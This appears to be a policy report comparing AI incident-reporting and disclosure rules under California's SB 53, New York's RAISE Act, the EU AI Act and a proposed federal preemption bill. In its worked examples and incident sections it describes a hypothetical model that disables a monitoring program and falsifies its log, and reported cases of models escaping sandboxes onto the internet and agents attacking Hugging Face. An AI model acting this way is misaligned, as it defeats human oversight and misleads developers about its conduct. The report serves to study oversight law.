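Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the other methods the Trump administration then tried. In December 2025 an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state AI laws.

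An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court to block it. The task force can still put pressure on a state. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

The FRONTIER Act would have more force because Congress can override state law. The July version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The word "new" could mean that existing state duties would survive, but the summary from Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. If the bill passed in that form, a court might have to decide which reading is correct.

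The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to set up the reporting system. If the state duties ended as soon as it became law, a developer might have no office to report to for six months. In a statement that Capitol Releases republished, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the bill, asked Congress not to override state laws until the federal replacements were ready.

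Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal law but keep more protective ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also widen incident reporting. Trahan had not released its full text by 29 November.

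The July version would probably block California's proposed 48-hour deadline, while a federal floor of 72 hours would let it stand. The comparison would be harder if California kept its narrow list of incidents but required reports sooner. Its law would then be stricter than the federal one on speed but weaker on coverage, and the federal law would have to specify whether officials should compare the rules one by one or as a whole.

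Congress has moved slowly. In September Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January, it lapses and its supporters must reintroduce it. An earlier draft by the same two sponsors would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who wants his state to require incident reports, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", Keith reported.

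Not all state officials defend laws like SB 53 in particular. The National Governors Association wants Washington to oversee risks of national and international scope and states to govern how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Under that division, catastrophic risk is arguably a federal responsibility. Fiefia also thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A federal bill that took over incident reporting but left state laws on children's safety and deepfakes in place might therefore meet less resistance than the 2025 moratorium did.

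### What the states may pass on

SB 53 lets Cal OES or the Attorney General send critical safety incident reports, and reports from covered employees, to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, but they may still send a sensitive report. For example, an official could decide that a federal agency needs to see a description of a weakness even though a leak would be dangerous.

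Sharing reports could make up for Cal OES's lack of specialists. For example, the agency could send a report about a deceptive model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose staff already test frontier models, and ask whether other models might behave the same way. The federal Freedom of Information Act would then apply to the center's copy. Federal officials could not withhold it under SB 53's exemption, but they could probably do so under the federal exemption for confidential commercial information.

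The list of documents that California officials may share omits internal-use summaries. The omission was probably deliberate, because the next subdivision, which exempts documents from the public records law, names the summaries separately. Cal OES therefore has no clear authority to show a summary to the Governor or even to the Attorney General, who would have to sue if a summary was misleading.

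New York gives its DFS office much more freedom. The office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. It may weigh the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with others. It may also consider trade secrets and security but, unlike in California, it doesn't have to.

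"Governmental entities" in New York's statute could include Cal OES, federal agencies and perhaps foreign regulators, since the statute does not limit the phrase to American ones. California's list is narrower because "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California's own, so Cal OES has no explicit authority to send a report to New York or the EU. In practice, New York may therefore share more with California than it receives in return.

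### Sharing with the EU

Article 78 of the AI Act allows the European Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU when necessary. The exchange must comply with the relevant international and trade agreements, and the parties must already have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Commission does not appear to have made such an arrangement on AI with Cal OES, the DFS office or any US federal agency.

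European authorities have made similar arrangements with American regulators in other fields. In 2017 the Commission and the European Medicines Agency signed a confidentiality commitment with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that allowed the FDA to share full inspection reports, including trade secrets. That year the European Banking Authority also agreed a framework for cooperation in bank crises with several American regulators, including New York's Department of Financial Services. The Commission could therefore plausibly treat a state department as a regulator of a third country under Article 78.

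Confidentiality is a harder problem for the states. Their special exemptions from public records laws cover incident reports submitted under the state law. A Model Report or incident report from the AI Office would not clearly qualify, so state officials might have to rely on general exemptions for trade secrets or investigations. The Commission could reasonably doubt whether those would protect the documents adequately. Legislators could solve the problem by extending the special exemptions to documents from foreign regulators.

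Without a sharing arrangement, a company could give the AI Office permission to discuss its report with American officials. Competition authorities often ask merging companies for this kind of waiver. A company under investigation in several places might refuse, but one that wanted help tracing thieves would have good reason to agree. The AI Office could also publish a general warning that contained no confidential information, which Cal OES could read.

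### An example: who learns about the stolen model

In the earlier example, a company that has signed the Code discovers on 4 January 2027 that intruders have copied its model's weights. On 12 January it learns that the intruders used the model in an attack that injured a factory worker. The table applies if the company files on the last permitted day and neither state has designated a federal standard.

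| Authority | What the company must send it | What other authorities may tell it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Report on the theft by 9 January, report on the injury by 27 January, regular updates and a final report with the root cause | The DFS office may arguably share its report; SB 53 gives Cal OES no explicit authority to do so |
| DFS office | Short incident report by 15 January | The AI Office may share confidential details only under an arrangement or with the company's permission; SB 53 gives Cal OES no explicit authority to share |
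| Cal OES | Short incident report by 27 January | The DFS office may share its report from 15 January; the AI Office faces the same limits as with New York |
| US federal agencies | Nothing under these three laws | The DFS office and Cal OES may each share their reports |

From 9 to 15 January, the AI Office might be the only one of these authorities that knew about the theft. If it told New York or California in confidence, they could warn factories and hospitals before the thieves used the model again. Article 78 would normally prevent that disclosure, but the AI Office could tell national authorities in Europe.

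The DFS office could send its report to Cal OES on 15 January, 12 days before California's deadline. Neither state would automatically see the root cause analysis that the company later sent to Brussels. Officials could ask the company for a copy, but it would not have to give them one unless an investigation compelled it to.

Federal deference would change California's position most. If both states had designated a 72-hour federal standard and the company had chosen to follow it, it would report to a federal agency by 15 January and send the DFS office a copy at the same time. It would owe Cal OES no incident report, so California's emergency officials would have to rely on New York or federal officials to forward theirs.

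## What the authorities must publish

Officials can share some filed reports with one another, but most people will learn about them only from what an authority publishes. California and New York must each produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents without identifying the companies. The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the AI Act does not require it to publish anything about incidents or Model Reports. All three authorities may publish more, within their confidentiality rules.

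| Authority | What it must produce | From | Who must receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Yearly report on critical safety incidents | 1 January 2027 | Legislature and Governor |
| California Attorney General | Yearly report on what covered employees have disclosed | 1 January 2027 | Legislature and Governor |
| DFS office | Yearly report on critical safety incidents and frontier model safety | 1 January 2028 | Governor and legislative leaders |
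| DFS office | List of large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement | No date set | The public |
| European Commission | List of models with systemic risk | No date set | The public |
| European Commission | Review of how the AI Act is working, every four years | 2 August 2029 | European Parliament, EU governments and the public |

### California's yearly reports

Cal OES's report must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed since its previous report, according to Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53. The first report should cover all incidents reviewed since the law took effect in January 2026. SB 53 sets no deadline for reviewing an incident, so if a company reports one in December and officials finish reviewing it in January, it may not appear in a report for another year.

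The law requires a report "beginning January 1, 2027", which could mean on that day or at some point in 2027. The law firm Fisher Phillips takes it to mean that Cal OES must begin reporting by 1 January. On that reading, the office would have to finish writing the report before the end of the year it covers.

Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that another law prohibits it from disclosing. When it sends an incident report to other officials, Cal OES must only "strongly consider" similar risks and may still send it. SB 53 gives companies no right to see a draft, so Cal OES makes the first judgement about what counts as a trade secret.

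SB 53 does not define "anonymized" or "aggregated", or specify whose identity Cal OES must hide. The developer's is the obvious candidate, since developers file most of the reports. "Information" is broader than "statistics", so the office could explain in general terms what went wrong and how companies responded. It could probably also comply by publishing a single page of totals.

The yearly report covers only critical safety incidents, so it does not draw on the internal-use summaries. However, the incident form records whether an incident was associated with internal use, so Cal OES could report what share of incidents were.

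The Attorney General's report covers disclosures by covered employees and must protect both their confidentiality and the companies' secrets. This could leave little to publish. A safety team may have only a dozen members, so a manager who read about a concern over a particular test might guess who had raised it. The report also can't include concerns that employees raised only through a company's internal channel.

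Legislators could still learn something by comparing the two reports. For example, if the Attorney General recorded four allegations that companies had hidden incidents and Cal OES recorded no incidents, legislators would have good reason to ask both offices why.

### Will the public see California's reports?

SB 53 requires each office to "produce" its report and "transmit" it to the Legislature and the Governor, but does not require the office to publish it. The July 2025 version of the bill did require publication. The California State Assembly's analysis of that version describes a yearly summary of incident and whistleblower reports that the Attorney General would "publish".

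The change of wording probably makes little practical difference. The enacted law's findings, which AGORA reproduces, list sharing information with the public among the main ways to increase transparency, and Fisher Phillips describes the Attorney General's duty as a duty to publish. The exemptions from the public records law cover the reports that companies and employees file, not the yearly reports that officials write from them, so a journalist could request a yearly report. California's Legislative Counsel also keeps a public list of the reports that agencies submit to the Legislature, so people should at least be able to find out that a yearly report exists.

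Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* web page includes papers on earthquake warnings, fire services and school cybersecurity. In August 2026 the page listed nothing on SB 53, and the first report does not appear to have come out since.

No count of filings appears to have been published either. The August 2026 copy of Cal OES's page about its reporting portal explains what people can submit but gives no figures. Until the first yearly report is published, outsiders can't tell how many reports the portal has received, if any.

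### New York's yearly report

The DFS office's first report will come a year after California's. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment requires it to include:

- anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed since its previous report;
- any information that the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models;
- recommended changes to the law, if any;
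- any developments relevant to the law's purposes.

The office's report must leave out the same kinds of sensitive information as Cal OES's. The office must send it to the Governor, the leaders of both parties in each house, and the chairs and senior minority members of two technology committees. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act does not explicitly require the office to publish the report.

Under the second item on the list, New York's DFS office could describe patterns in the internal-use summaries, for example that three companies had found models evading their monitoring during tests. California's law does not spell out this option. The office must restrict access to the summaries themselves, but a general statement that identified nobody would probably comply. The office decides what is relevant, however, so it could also leave the summaries out.

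The DFS office could use its rulemaking power to go further, for example by requiring a company to publish its own account of an incident. That account would name the company, which the office's yearly report cannot do.

### What the European Commission must publish

Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property and trade secrets. A company may have to notify the Commission of a model during training, while its existence is still secret. The Commission could reasonably wait until the model is released to list it.

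The list should show which models have the heaviest duties, but it does not have to show whether a provider has reported an incident, signed the Code or sent a Model Report.

The AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish information about the incidents that providers of general-purpose models report, even as a yearly total. It doesn't require the Office to publish its findings from Model Reports either, and the Code leaves it to companies to publish summaries. Professional secrecy rules would stop the Office from revealing a company's confidential information, but probably not from publishing statistics.

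Statistics would be safer to publish in the EU than in California. The EU's threshold for computing power is lower and its definition of a serious incident is broader, so the AI Office should receive more reports from more companies. If it announced that it had received 40 reports, 15 of them about cybersecurity, it would reveal little about any one provider.

The Act also does not explicitly require publication of decisions against model providers. Article 101 requires the Commission to inform the European AI Board, made up of representatives of EU member countries, about fines "as appropriate". By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions, including the companies' names and any penalties. The Commission would probably announce a large AI fine anyway, as it does in competition cases, but it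 might be less inclined to publicise a request that a company change its safeguards.

The four-yearly review must be public and must assess how enforcement is organised. The Commission could include incident totals, but the Act does not require them, and many of the models involved would be obsolete by August 2029.

### An example: two incidents among eight developers

Suppose eight companies have filed disclosure statements in New York, so their names are public. In January 2027 intruders steal the weights of Company A's model and use them in an attack that injures a factory worker. Newspapers report the attack. In September a new model at Company B, while writing code for the company's engineers, switches off a monitoring program and falsifies the program's log. Company B decides that this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and reports it to the authorities, but no journalist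 finds out.

Cal OES reviews both incidents before writing its next yearly report. Readers will recognise the theft even if the report doesn't name the company. They can then use the other details to work out which company had the second incident.

| Detail in the yearly report | What a reader could infer about the second incident | Companies left |
|---|---|---|
| There were two incidents | Any of the eight could have had it, including Company A | 8 |
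| They happened at different companies | It wasn't Company A | 7 |
| The second involved internal use of an unreleased model | Only three of the seven released a new model later in 2027, so it was probably one of them | 3 |
| The second happened in September | Two of the three released their models in June and July, and Company B released its model in October | 1 |

Company B's transparency report gives the release date, so anyone could make the last inference. The inference could also be wrong. If a fourth company had been using an unreleased model in-house, it could have had the incident while the press blamed Company B.

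To protect Company B, Cal OES would have to remove the month and the reference to internal use. It should also avoid stating how many companies were involved. It could then report that it had reviewed two incidents: a theft of model weights that led to an injury, and a model's deception of its developer. The public would learn that the second incident had taken place and that the developer thought it serious, but not how the model deceived the developer, whether the company had fixed the problem or whether other companies' models might do the same.

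A very cautious office might not publish even the totals. To protect privacy, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention hides county death counts from one to nine in its public database. SB 53 sets no such minimum, and a company needs less protection than a bereaved family, but combining only two cases may conceal little about either.

Rival developers could narrow the search further. Company C knows that it had no incident, so it would have one fewer candidate to consider than the public.

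New York's report could also accidentally expose Company B. Suppose Company B used the model only in California, so it owed the DFS office no report. California would publish a total of two incidents and New York one. If Company B were the only one of the eight without an office in New York, a careful reader could identify it from the difference between the totals. The two offices could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on how much detail to publish.

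Cal OES could give other developers more useful information by publishing lessons from incidents instead of describing the events. For example, it could advise companies to run monitoring software on machines that the monitored model cannot change, without giving a date or any detail about the company involved. But Cal OES would first have to know what caused the incident, and its form requires only a short statement.

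Cal OES could more easily keep companies anonymous if they had to report more incidents, as the state's November proposals recommend. If companies reported 200 incidents in a year, Cal OES could publish totals by type and by quarter without identifying any one company. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists no recommendations about the yearly report, so if legislators expanded the reporting duty, they would also have to decide whether to ask Cal OES to publish more.

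### A year with no reported incidents

Cal OES's first report could well include no incidents. It covers the year in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the office does not consider that attack reportable.

KQED describes two other cases that would probably be missing. In one, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a sealed-off computer system and send a message. It did, then found a way onto the wider internet. In the other, which OpenAI disclosed in July, an unreleased model left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. KQED reports no injuries in either case.

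If the yearly report gave a total of zero, the public would know only that Cal OES had not reviewed any report that it accepted as a critical safety incident. There could be several reasons:

- nothing serious happened;
- something serious happened but nobody was hurt, and no model deceived its developer in the way the law describes;
- a company failed to notice an incident, or wrongly decided that it didn't qualify;
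- a company filed a report that Cal OES had not yet reviewed.

A total of zero incidents would be more informative if Cal OES also published how many large developers had sent internal-use summaries. If all eight had, readers would know that the companies were at least assessing their models and dealing with the office, but the zero would be much less reassuring if only two had. Cal OES could also publish the number of reports it had judged to fall outside the definition. Zero incidents with 30 rejected reports would suggest that companies were reporting freely and the law was too narrow.

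A count of zero reviewed incidents could also be a sign of a problem. If newspapers have reported an injury caused by a stolen frontier model but Cal OES has reviewed no incidents, either the company has not filed a report or the office has not finished its review.

KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches but has no similar public disclosure rule for these incidents. A company that notifies more than 500 Californians of a breach must send a copy of the notice to the Attorney General, whose website lists the notices by company. A year without breach notices would be surprising, because unauthorised access to personal data is common and the duty applies even if nobody is injured.

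*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment research institute, argues that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks to inform future policy. A yearly total would provide very little of that evidence, and none about near misses.

### How aviation publishes confidential reports

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Bommasani and colleagues cited as an example of confidential reporting, publishes individual reports, not just a yearly total. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it roughly 100,000 reports a year, most of them about mistakes and near misses. NASA's analysts remove the names of people and organisations and make dates and times less precise before adding reports to a public database.

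A typical record includes the month, a six-hour period of the day, the type of aircraft and the reporter's account of what happened. NASA regularly adds new records, publishes a monthly safety newsletter and sends alerts to aviation authorities and others who can fix a hazard. A mechanic who reads that another mechanic fitted a part backwards can check for the same mistake.

This works because aviation is so large. US air traffic controllers handle about 45,000 flights a day, so hundreds of crews could have written an account of a near miss in a common type of airliner in September. In the AI example, the month and one fact about the model were enough to identify Company B. Cal OES would have to remove far more detail to publish companies' accounts in NASA's format.

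NASA also warns readers not to use the database to estimate how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. SB 53 and the RAISE Act make reporting compulsory, so the number of reports under these laws should be better evidence of how common incidents are, though it still depends on how well each company detects them.

Another weakness in the comparison with aviation is that NASA's system is for events that did not end in an accident. When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes a report that names the airline and the manufacturer. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state AI laws require actual harm, so they resemble accidents more than near misses. If legislators followed aviation consistently, they would name the company when a stolen or uncontrolled model had injured someone, and keep names confidential mainly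 when a model had deceived its developer without injuring anyone.

Companies could fairly reply that they would then write their reports with lawsuits in mind. US federal law partly addresses this problem in aviation by barring people who sue for damages from using the safety board's accident reports as evidence. SB 53 has no similar protection. The safety board also has its own investigators and the power to obtain evidence, so it can check what a company says before publishing. Cal OES would mostly have the company's short statement, which is a poor basis for a public account that names anyone.

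### How the EU publishes cybersecurity incidents

The EU's cybersecurity rules are closer to the AI laws because companies must report serious incidents to the authorities, which then publish combined results. Under the NIS2 Directive, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, each country sends the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a summary every three months with anonymised and aggregated data on incidents, threats and near misses. Every six months, ENISA tells national authorities what it has found, and every two years it must issue a broader report on the state of cybersecurity in the EU.

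ENISA has also published yearly reports on failures in telephone and internet services. Its report for 2021 covered 168 incidents and found that malicious actions had caused 8% of them, up from 4% the year before. Readers could see a possible change in the threat without learning which operators had been attacked. Cal OES could not do this with two incidents, since one more malicious case could move the percentage from 50 to 67.

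The rules for banks and other financial firms are the most useful model for wording. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial supervisors must report every year, without naming firms, on at least:

- the number of major computer-related incidents;
- their nature;
- their effects on firms and customers;
- the remedies that firms adopted;
- the costs.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require only "information" about incidents. If the states adopted a similar list, they would also have to change their reporting forms, which have no questions about remedies or costs. Cal OES could then report that both companies in the example had restricted their models and that one person had been hurt, without identifying Company B.

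Yearly totals come too late to warn people in immediate danger, so NIS2 lets national authorities tell the public about a particular incident, after consulting the company, or require the company to do so. They may do this when the public needs the information to prevent or deal with an incident, or when disclosure is otherwise in the public interest. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. If the AI Office learned that thieves had a company's model, its clearest option would be to warn factories and hospitals in general terms, without revealing the company's confidential information.

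## How the EU scientific panel can raise an alarm

The AI Office does not have to publish what companies tell it, so the public depends on officials to notice a dangerous model and act. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can warn the Office by sending it a "qualified alert". The Office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its investigative powers. No rule requires anyone to tell the public about the alert or the decision.

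### Who sits on the panel

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) (the Implementing Regulation) sets out how it works. Members advise the AI Office on general-purpose models, for example on how to test them and which ones pose systemic risk. They also help national authorities on request.

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, for two-year terms that the Commission can renew. According to the Commission, most of them work in academia, and they have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped lead the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter, are also members.

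At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries should have between one and three members, if suitable candidates apply. Of the 60 people on the final list, 49 are from these countries, and every EU country has at least one.

Zenner (2025), who advises a member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that EU governments had pressed the Commission to include these quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert on the most advanced AI. He wanted more people from outside the leading companies who had tested models. The panel does include some, such as Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR AI.

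### Independence and secrecy

A member may not work for a provider of AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect the member's independence. A ban on all contracts would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot. Article 68 also forbids members to take instructions from anyone when they carry out the panel's tasks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*).

The ban on contracts applies to the expert and does not mention the expert's employer, so it does not automatically exclude a professor whose university receives money from an AI company or a researcher whose organisation tests models for a fee. ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group, warned the Commission in its letter *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that AI companies had invested heavily in academia to influence regulators indirectly. The evaluators Zenner wanted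 are among the most likely to have such links, because they need companies' cooperation to test unreleased models.

The Commission deals with these links mainly through disclosure. The form in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asks about the past five years, including:

- jobs, consultancy and unpaid posts;
- research support for the expert or the expert's institution;
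- opinions the expert has defended in an official position.

The declaration also covers current investments of more than €10,000 in a relevant company, patents, and the interests of close family members. The Commission decides whether a declared interest is a conflict. Instead of rejecting an expert, it can exclude them from particular discussions or votes.

Anyone can read the members' declarations on the Commission's website, although the Commission uses technical measures to keep them out of search engine results. A journalist can find out which members have links to a company, but not how they voted on an alert about it.

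Members must not disclose confidential information they acquire through the panel's work. They sign a declaration promising this, and the Commission can dismiss a member who breaks it. The EU treaty rule on professional secrecy binds them even after they leave the panel.

### When the panel can issue an alert

The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" either of two things:

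- a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete identifiable risk at Union level;
- a general-purpose AI model meets the conditions for being classed as a model with systemic risk.

Under the first ground, the panel can warn about any general-purpose model, even one trained with much less than 10^25 operations. The panel needs only a reason for suspicion, not proof. However, the words "concrete identifiable" probably exclude a general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor.

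The second ground concerns classification. Suppose a company trains a small, efficient model that performs as well as the largest ones but falls below the computing threshold, so the company never notifies the Commission. An alert from the panel could lead the Commission to designate the model as one with systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

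It is doubtful whether the panel can issue an alert about an unreleased model, because there is a dispute over whether the Act covers such models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked this dispute to the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the Act does not cover an unreleased model, the panel could still discuss it with the AI Office, but the Office would not have to respond within two weeks.

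### From proposal to decision

**Proposal.** Members may start preparing an alert at any time without a request or permission from the AI Office, and the Implementing Regulation sets no minimum number of members for doing so. However, the Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so this work would probably be unpaid.

**Vote.** A simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert, so a full panel needs 31 votes. A member who is absent, or whom the Commission has excluded because of a conflict of interest, therefore has the same effect as one who votes against. The panel's rules of procedure could make a majority easier to reach by counting members who do not object by a deadline as agreeing (a "silence procedure"). They could also add steps that make alerts harder to issue.

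The panel adopts its rules of procedure by majority vote, but its secretariat must propose the rules and agree to them. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, jointly provide the secretariat. The AI Office, which receives the panel's alerts, therefore has a veto over the detailed rules for issuing them.

An alert must give a contact point for the model's provider, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself. It sends the alert through a secure online system and can later correct or withdraw it.

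Within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, the AI Office must evaluate it and decide whether to take any measures. At any time before it decides, the Office can ask the panel for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel provides it. The Implementing Regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask.

If the AI Office decides to take no measures, it must close the alert, but the Implementing Regulation does not require it to give reasons. The Office does have to explain a refusal when the panel asks it to obtain information from a company. It must inform the European AI Board, which represents EU governments, before it launches a measure, but not when it closes an alert without one. Governments might therefore never learn that most of the panel was worried about a model.

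If the AI Office decides to act, the Commission may demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the provider to reduce the risk, and can go as far as restricting or withdrawing the model. The secretariat must appoint three panel members to advise the Commission. The Commission can also use these powers without an alert, and it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 without announcing one. The main practical effect of an alert is that the Office must decide by a deadline.

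### What company information the panel can see

The panel has no automatic access to Model Reports or incident reports. It can ask the Commission to obtain documents or information from a provider, but the procedure has several hurdles:

1. The panel member making the request must be a rapporteur, the person the Commission has appointed to lead a particular task.
2. At least a third of the panel, 20 of 60 members, must authorise the request.
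3. The request must show that the rapporteur cannot do the task without the information and is not asking for more than necessary.
4. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate, and must consider the company's trade secrets.
5. If the Office agrees, the Commission can send the request to the company and give the panel access to the answer.

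Members can start preparing an alert by themselves, but they can't ask for a company's records until the Commission appoints a rapporteur. Without one, they have to base the alert on public sources and their own research.

Only the rapporteur and the contributors appointed to help, normally two, may read what the company sends, and only for a limited time. The other 57 members might then have to vote on an alert without reading the strongest evidence for it, and some would understandably hesitate to accuse a company on the word of three colleagues. The restriction protects trade secrets and makes leaks less likely, but it would be easier to defend if more members could read the records before an important vote.

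This procedure covers new requests to companies, not documents that the AI Office already holds. The Implementing Regulation does not forbid the Office to show panel members a Model Report when it asks for their advice, and their duty of secrecy would apply. But the Office decides whether to show them a report, and which one. The Commission can also appoint a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, and that member would probably see far more than the rest of the panel.

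### Who may publish an alert or an opinion

The Implementing Regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay, unless publication would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The Regulation doesn't define strategic interests, and the secretariat makes the first decision about what they include.

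The better reading of the Implementing Regulation is that nobody has to publish a qualified alert. Alerts are not on the list of documents that the secretariat must publish, and other parts of the Regulation name alerts separately when they are meant to cover them. An alert could arguably count as an opinion, which is on the list, because issuing alerts is one of the panel's tasks under Article 68.

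| Document or statement | Does anyone have to publish it? | Could someone publish it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion or recommendation | Yes, the secretariat, with the exceptions above | Not needed |
| Conclusions of a panel hearing | Yes, on a Commission website | Not needed |
| Qualified alert | No | The AI Office could, without the confidential parts; the panel has no explicit power to |
| AI Office's decision on an alert | No | The AI Office could, without the confidential parts |
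| Minutes of panel meetings | No, unless the panel's rules of procedure require it | The secretariat could, without the confidential parts |
| A member's own views | No | The member could, without confidential information |

The panel can still address the public in two ways. Members may take on the panel's other tasks on their own initiative, so they could write an opinion about the same risk as an alert. The secretariat would have to publish the opinion unless one of the exceptions applied. The panel could also hold a hearing with outside researchers and companies to gather evidence for an alert. At least three members must request a hearing, and the chair then decides whether to ask the secretariat to organise it. The Commission must publish the hearing's conclusions, but it doesn't have to publish the alert that follows.

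There are good reasons not to publish an alert immediately. An alert rests on suspicion, and publishing it could drive customers away from a company if the suspicion is mistaken, or show criminals which model to use if it is correct. These reasons become much weaker once the AI Office has closed the alert, especially when the panel was concerned only with the model's classification. The Commission could at least publish how many alerts it has received and how many it has closed without action, which would not identify any company or weakness.

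A journalist could request a closed alert under the EU's law on access to documents, but would first have to suspect that it existed.

### What a single member may say in public

Panel members must keep secret any confidential information they learn through the panel's work, but they may speak and write about anything that is not confidential. For example, a member can criticise a company's published safety summary or explain why a research paper is alarming. Members who often do this may have to declare it, and the Commission could keep them out of a task if it decided they were no longer impartial.

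Several members have commented publicly on the 2026 incidents. El Cronista's *UN*, a report on a September conference in New York, quoted Moës and Gleave on the loss of control of AI agents. They said there had been no major catastrophe so far either by chance or because the agents had very specific goals. Bengio also leads a separate United Nations scientific panel on AI, which published a brief on the Hugging Face attack that month. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, he said the conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

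Members' organisations can also put pressure on the Commission. The Future Society, the think tank that Moës runs, joined an open letter urging EU leaders to fully enforce the rules on frontier AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the letter asked for evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The letter also called on the EU to check companies' claims itself, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare.

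The Implementing Regulation doesn't specify whether members may reveal that the panel has issued an alert, or that they proposed one and lost the vote. The Commission could dismiss a member who revealed an alert, arguing that this warned the company before an investigation. That argument would be hard to defend after the Office had closed the alert, but a cautious member would probably stay silent anyway.

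### What the panel has done so far

The Commission does not appear to have published any alert, opinion, recommendation or minutes from the panel since June 2026. It does not appear to have published the panel's rules of procedure either, though the Implementing Regulation requires this once the panel has adopted them. Alerts can stay secret, so the panel may have issued one that outsiders do not know about.

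The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reported that members had since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. The Commission did not say whether panel members would see the answers.

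Members first met in person at the panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November, where they discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The panel has therefore influenced what officials ask companies, but the public has seen only the Commission's short summaries of the panel's work.

### An example: a paper about a model on sale

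Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a panel member reads a paper in which university researchers report that a model already on sale in Europe can find and exploit unknown flaws in hospital software with very little human help. The company has signed the Code of Practice, but its published safety summary does not mention this ability.

The member can write about the paper the same day, because it is public. She can't tell whether the AI Office already knows about the ability, because the company may have described it fully in its Model Report and left it out of the public summary to avoid attracting attackers. She can ask officials informally, but they don't have to tell her.

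She could also try to get the company's test records. If the Commission appointed her rapporteur, 20 members backed her and she sent a complete request on 8 March, the AI Office would have to decide by 22 March. If it refused, it would have to explain why. If it agreed, the company would have to answer by the date in the Commission's request, and she and two colleagues could read the records.

Suppose instead that she drafts an alert from the paper alone and the panel votes on 1 April.

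| What happens next | What the panel learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 31 members support the alert | The result of the vote | Nothing official |
| The AI Office closes the alert by 15 April | That it is closed, but not necessarily why | Nothing official |
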